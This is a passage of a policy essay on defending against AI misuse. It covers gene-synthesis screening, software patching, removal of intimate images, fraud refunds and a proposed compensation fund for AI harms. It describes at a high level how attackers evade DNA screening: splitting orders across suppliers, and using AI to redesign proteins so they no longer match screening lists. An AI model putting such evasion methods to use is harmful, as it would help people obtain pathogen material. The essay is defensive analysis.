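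Privately funded laboratories and individuals fall outside it. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that 25 per cent of American human-pathogen research has no federal funding. Someone planning an attack is also unlikely to seek it. NTI wants Congress to close the gap by merging two bipartisan bills. One of them, the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act*, describes screening as a "stopgap" while the government develops a broader system. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that an American law could reduce the risk from roughly half of the world's orders, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to keep their American customers.

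The European Union is considering mandatory screening, with fines of up to 5 per cent of a supplier's worldwide revenue. Britain has only voluntary guidance, though Berita Harian's *Britain perketat kawalan AI elak senjata biologi* (2026) reports plans to tighten control of AI in gene synthesis.

Current screening of nucleic acid orders has serious gaps. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, report that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have publicly identifiable screening. Others may screen without announcing it, but suppliers that don't screen can deliver faster and charge less. In a test they cite, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped fragments to a fictitious organisation with no laboratory, and together the fragments would have been enough to reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus. AI can make screening harder by redesigning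 a listed protein so that it still works but no longer resembles the version on the list.

The American policy on synthetic DNA will not stop all of this. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warns that an attacker could order short pieces of DNA from several suppliers and join them (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University adds that the policy leaves out benchtop machines already in use, and that people can alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch.

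*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a target for 2030 under which 90 per cent of suppliers would correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose a buyer sends the same dangerous order to ten suppliers, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of catching it. All ten would catch it only 35 per cent of the time, so the buyer would succeed 65 per cent of the time. On average, however, nine of the ten would flag the order, so protection depends largely on whether anyone compares their reports. Under the new American policy, screeners will send these reports directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.

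### Repairing software

A flaw in a program remains dangerous until the program's maker has written a fix and users have installed it. Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited flaws within 24 hours of learning of them, and from December 2027 they must also provide security updates. Volunteers who write free software outside any business have neither duty, although many commercial products contain their code.

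AI has made software flaws much easier to find than to fix. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations a powerful model to help secure their software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes the security firm VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. On those figures, maintainers had fixed about 4 per cent.

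More than 100,000 software flaws were publicly recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. Attackers exploit only about 1.4 per cent of recorded flaws, so a maintainer who could predict which ones would have far fewer urgent repairs to make. But publishing a repair can point attackers to the flaw, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed. Installing repairs in a hurry can also cause failures. The Associated Press reported in November that the US director of national intelligence had attributed an outage at the National Security Agency to the rush to install repairs.

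Installing available security patches promptly would still help a great deal, because the attacks that Britain's cybersecurity agency described in autumn 2026 used weaknesses that were already known.

### Removing images and refunding fraud

The Take It Down Act, which the United States enacted in May 2025, requires online platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows. The rule has applied to platforms since May 2026 and covers both real photographs and AI-generated fakes. The victim must identify the image, sign the request and state that they did not consent, but they don't need to know who made or posted the image. The platform must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission can sue platforms that don't comply.

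An experiment from before the Act suggests that a legal duty makes a large difference. In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Qiwei and colleagues (2024) posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X and reported them from other accounts, half as copyright infringement and half as nudity without consent. X removed all the images reported for copyright, which American law gives platforms a strong reason to do, within 25 hours, but none of the others in more than three weeks. The experiment was small and covered only one platform.

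The Act doesn't cover email, and a website abroad may ignore it. The victim may have to make a new request for a slightly altered copy, because it is no longer identical. Everyone at a school could also see a picture within the 48 hours allowed for removal. A service called StopNCII can act earlier, but only if the victim already has the image. It calculates a code from the image on the victim's own device and passes the code to participating platforms, which can then block matching uploads.

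Fraud victims in Britain have stronger protection. Since October 2024, payment firms there have generally had to refund people tricked into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. They can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable, and they can deduct up to £100. The rules don't cover transfers abroad, cash or cryptocurrency.

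If the pensioner in the invented case lived in Britain and had sent £20,000 to a British account, she would probably get nearly all of it back. Nobody would have to identify the fraudster or show that a model had written his messages. In the United States, federal law generally makes banks refund transfers a customer did not authorise, but not those a fraudster persuaded the customer to make.

Banks can also stop some frauds before the money leaves. British and euro-area banks compare the name a customer types with the name on the receiving account and warn of a mismatch. A fraudster can get round this by telling the victim to pay a "friend" whose account the fraudster controls. British firms may also delay a payment for up to three extra working days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

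These protections are hard to evaluate. According to the trade body UK Finance, the number of such frauds fell by 20 per cent in 2024, but the money lost fell by only 2 per cent. The refund rule was in force for only the last twelve weeks of that year, so it can't explain much of either change. The rule does give receiving banks a reason to look for accounts that fraudsters use, because those banks now pay half the refund.

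### The case for defences outside the model

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defences against misuse should lie mainly outside the model. For example, a phishing email might ask an employee to open an attachment before a deadline. The words are ordinary, and the harm is in the attachment, which the model never sees. A model could reliably avoid writing such emails only by refusing to write emails at all, whereas a mail filter can examine the attachment.

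Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument about biological weapons. Much of the information is already online, and the harder steps are getting materials, growing the pathogen and spreading it. Most of the questions a person would ask while doing this would be about general biology, so a model that refused them all would be useless to biologists. They accept a few exceptions, such as images of child sexual abuse, which are wrong whatever anyone does with them. They originally listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, but withdrew it because a model cannot verify whether the person consented.

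Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures make sense inside the model. The experiments on filtering training data support this, because a model trained without virology data is less useful to an attacker in any setting. The argument from context is most convincing for the begging letter to the pensioner, which would be harmless if a real grandson had sent it. It is weaker when a user openly asks for a weapon, or when an AI agent carries out a whole attack and has information about the purpose of each step. But greywren's version of Heron would comply even then, so only a defence outside the model could prevent the harm.

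Some of the essay's evidence is also dated. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor judged that open models' ability to find software flaws automatically added little risk, but that judgment is harder to defend after the results from GLM-5.3.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) want protection that does not depend on controlling who has a model, because they expect AI to keep improving quickly and capable models to remain widely available. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence and argue that it must become central. They also expect people and organisations to change more slowly than the technology, which would limit how fast AI transforms society.

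If institutions are the bottleneck in adopting AI, that also weakens the case for relying on resilience, because their slowness may hinder defence more than crime. A hospital that takes years to adopt AI may also take months to install a security update, while a fraudster can switch to a new model in an afternoon.

Governments and companies have begun to spend more on resilience. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announces a British laboratory backed by up to £300 million from the government and companies. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion for resilience. But that pledge is voluntary, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in 2024 that outside defences impose a great cost on the rest of society and that no legal tool makes developers bear their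 share.

### When attack outruns defence

Some harms grow faster than anyone can respond. If cases of a new disease double every five days, one infection becomes about a million in 100 days. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, aims to develop a vaccine against a new threat within 100 days. The first widely tested Covid-19 vaccine took about eleven months. Gronvall therefore wants more money for vaccine research and hospital preparation, which would help whether an epidemic was natural or deliberate.

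Defenders can gain time if a dangerous ability appears first in a closed model. Helen Toner (2025), in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*, calls the period before such an ability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". The developer would warn the people who can defend against the ability, and perhaps let them use the model early, as Anthropic did with Glasswing. Narayanan and Kapoor also want tests to give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, because they think every model can be misused.

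The buffer is short, since on Epoch AI's estimates open models catch up within about four to seven months. Recent defences have taken much longer:

| Defence | Start | Finish | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US policy on DNA screening | Presidential order, May 2025 | Full effect, October 2027 | 29 months |
| EU duty to report exploited software flaws | Law in force, December 2024 | Duty applies, September 2026 | 21 months |
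| US duty to remove intimate images | Law enacted, May 2025 | Duty applies, May 2026 | 12 months |
| Covid-19 vaccine | Virus sequence published, January 2020 | British approval, December 2020 | 11 months |

A few months between a closed model gaining a dangerous ability and an open model matching it may be enough to repair the most important programs, but new laws and vaccines would arrive after the open release. Work on those has to begin before any model has the ability, based on a forecast. Defenders have less time if a developer keeps a discovery to itself, and none if an open model is the first to have the ability.

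### Funds for untraced drivers and unknown ships

The Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates people injured by hit-and-run drivers in Britain. Every insurer that sells compulsory motor cover must belong to the bureau and pay a levy, which it recovers through customers' premiums. A claimant must show that an untraced driver caused the injury and would probably have been liable for it. The bureau does not pay passengers who chose to travel in a vehicle they knew was stolen or uninsured. It also generally does not pay for property damage caused by an unidentified vehicle unless someone was also seriously hurt.

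An international fund set up under a 1992 treaty pays for oil spills from tankers, including tankers that nobody can identify. Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil a year by sea in member countries finance the fund, each in proportion to the amount it receives. A claimant must prove that the oil came from a tanker but need not say which one. The fund does not cover spills from warships or spills caused by war. Total compensation for any one spill, including what the shipowner pays, is limited to somewhat less than $300 million.

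In February 2021, tar washed up along much of Israel's coast, and investigators did not identify the ship that spilled it. The fund still agreed to pay compensation because the evidence indicated that the tar was crude oil from a passing tanker.

In both schemes, the harm usually shows what kind of thing caused it, even when the person responsible can't be found. A pedestrian's broken leg and a witness can prove that there was a car, and chemists can recognise crude oil on a beach. But a fraudulent message seldom shows whether a person or a model wrote it.

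### A fund for harm from AI

The closest equivalents of the oil importers would be the largest AI developers and the companies that sell or rent out AI processors. There are few of them, and their sales are easier to measure than the use of a free model like Heron. In an invented example, 20,000 victims a year receive an average of $25,000 each, for a total of $500 million. If the contributing companies had combined sales of $500 billion, a levy of 0.1 per cent would cover these payments, but not the cost of running the fund. The actual number of claims would depend mostly on which harms qualified.

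Fake intimate images would be a good place for a compensation fund to start. The victim can usually show that the scene never took place, and the fund could pay without finding out which program made the picture. A few of the pictures would be made with ordinary editing software rather than AI, but investigating each one might cost more than paying the claim.

Physical injuries could qualify if a device or a company's records showed that a model was involved. The man in the invented case who took a dangerous dose of medicine could prove this easily, because modelbarn's copy of Heron is on his own computer, perhaps with a record of the conversation. A poisoning victim would have to wait until the police found the poisoner's computer, if they ever did.

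The pensioner would be the hardest to help. She would get nothing if the fund required proof that a model had written the messages, but without that requirement the AI industry would pay for almost every fraud. The British refund rule suits her better because it depends only on how the money left her account.

Lawmakers could make proof easier by listing harms for which the fund would presume that AI was involved. Under the US programme for vaccine injuries, which is financed by a tax on each dose, claimants don't have to prove that the vaccine caused a listed injury if it appeared within a set time after vaccination. Lawmakers would have to revise an AI list regularly, and a broad list would attract claims for harm that had nothing to do with AI.

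The fund would also have to confirm that there was nobody to sue. It could require a police report and a reasonable attempt to trace the wrongdoer, then pay the victim in return for taking over their claim. This could make some offenders easier to find, because a fund with 500 complaints about the same account could afford the court orders needed to trace it, which a single victim rarely can.

A catastrophe would exhaust a compensation fund, so the largest risks would still require compulsory insurance for developers. The EU's Product Liability Directive allows national compensation schemes but does not require them, and it covers only defective products.

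### Paying victims without deterring anyone

A compensation fund that developers finance equally pays victims but gives each developer little reason to prevent harm. Suppose the fund has 20 contributors, and one of them, Norvale, could spend $50,000 a year on a precaution that would reduce claims by $100,000. Norvale's contribution would fall by only $5,000, so it would lose $45,000 by taking the precaution. If each developer instead paid for the claims arising from its own models, Norvale would save the full $100,000 and gain $50,000 overall.

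The oil fund has the same weakness, since an importer pays the same per tonne whether it hires well-maintained tankers or rusting ones. The British refund rule does better because a bank that lets fraudsters open many accounts has to pay for more refunds.

An AI fund couldn't easily copy the banks' rule, because investigators seldom know which model an offender used. It could instead base contributions on independent tests before release. A developer would pay less if its model still lacked knowledge of virology after testers had removed its safeguards and fine-tuned it, or if its image generator had never learned to produce nudity. This would give developers a reason to reduce the risks that the tests measured, but not other risks.

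None of these formulas would affect greywren, who pays nothing into the fund and loses nothing when it compensates a victim. That would change only if the fund used its claims records to identify greywren.
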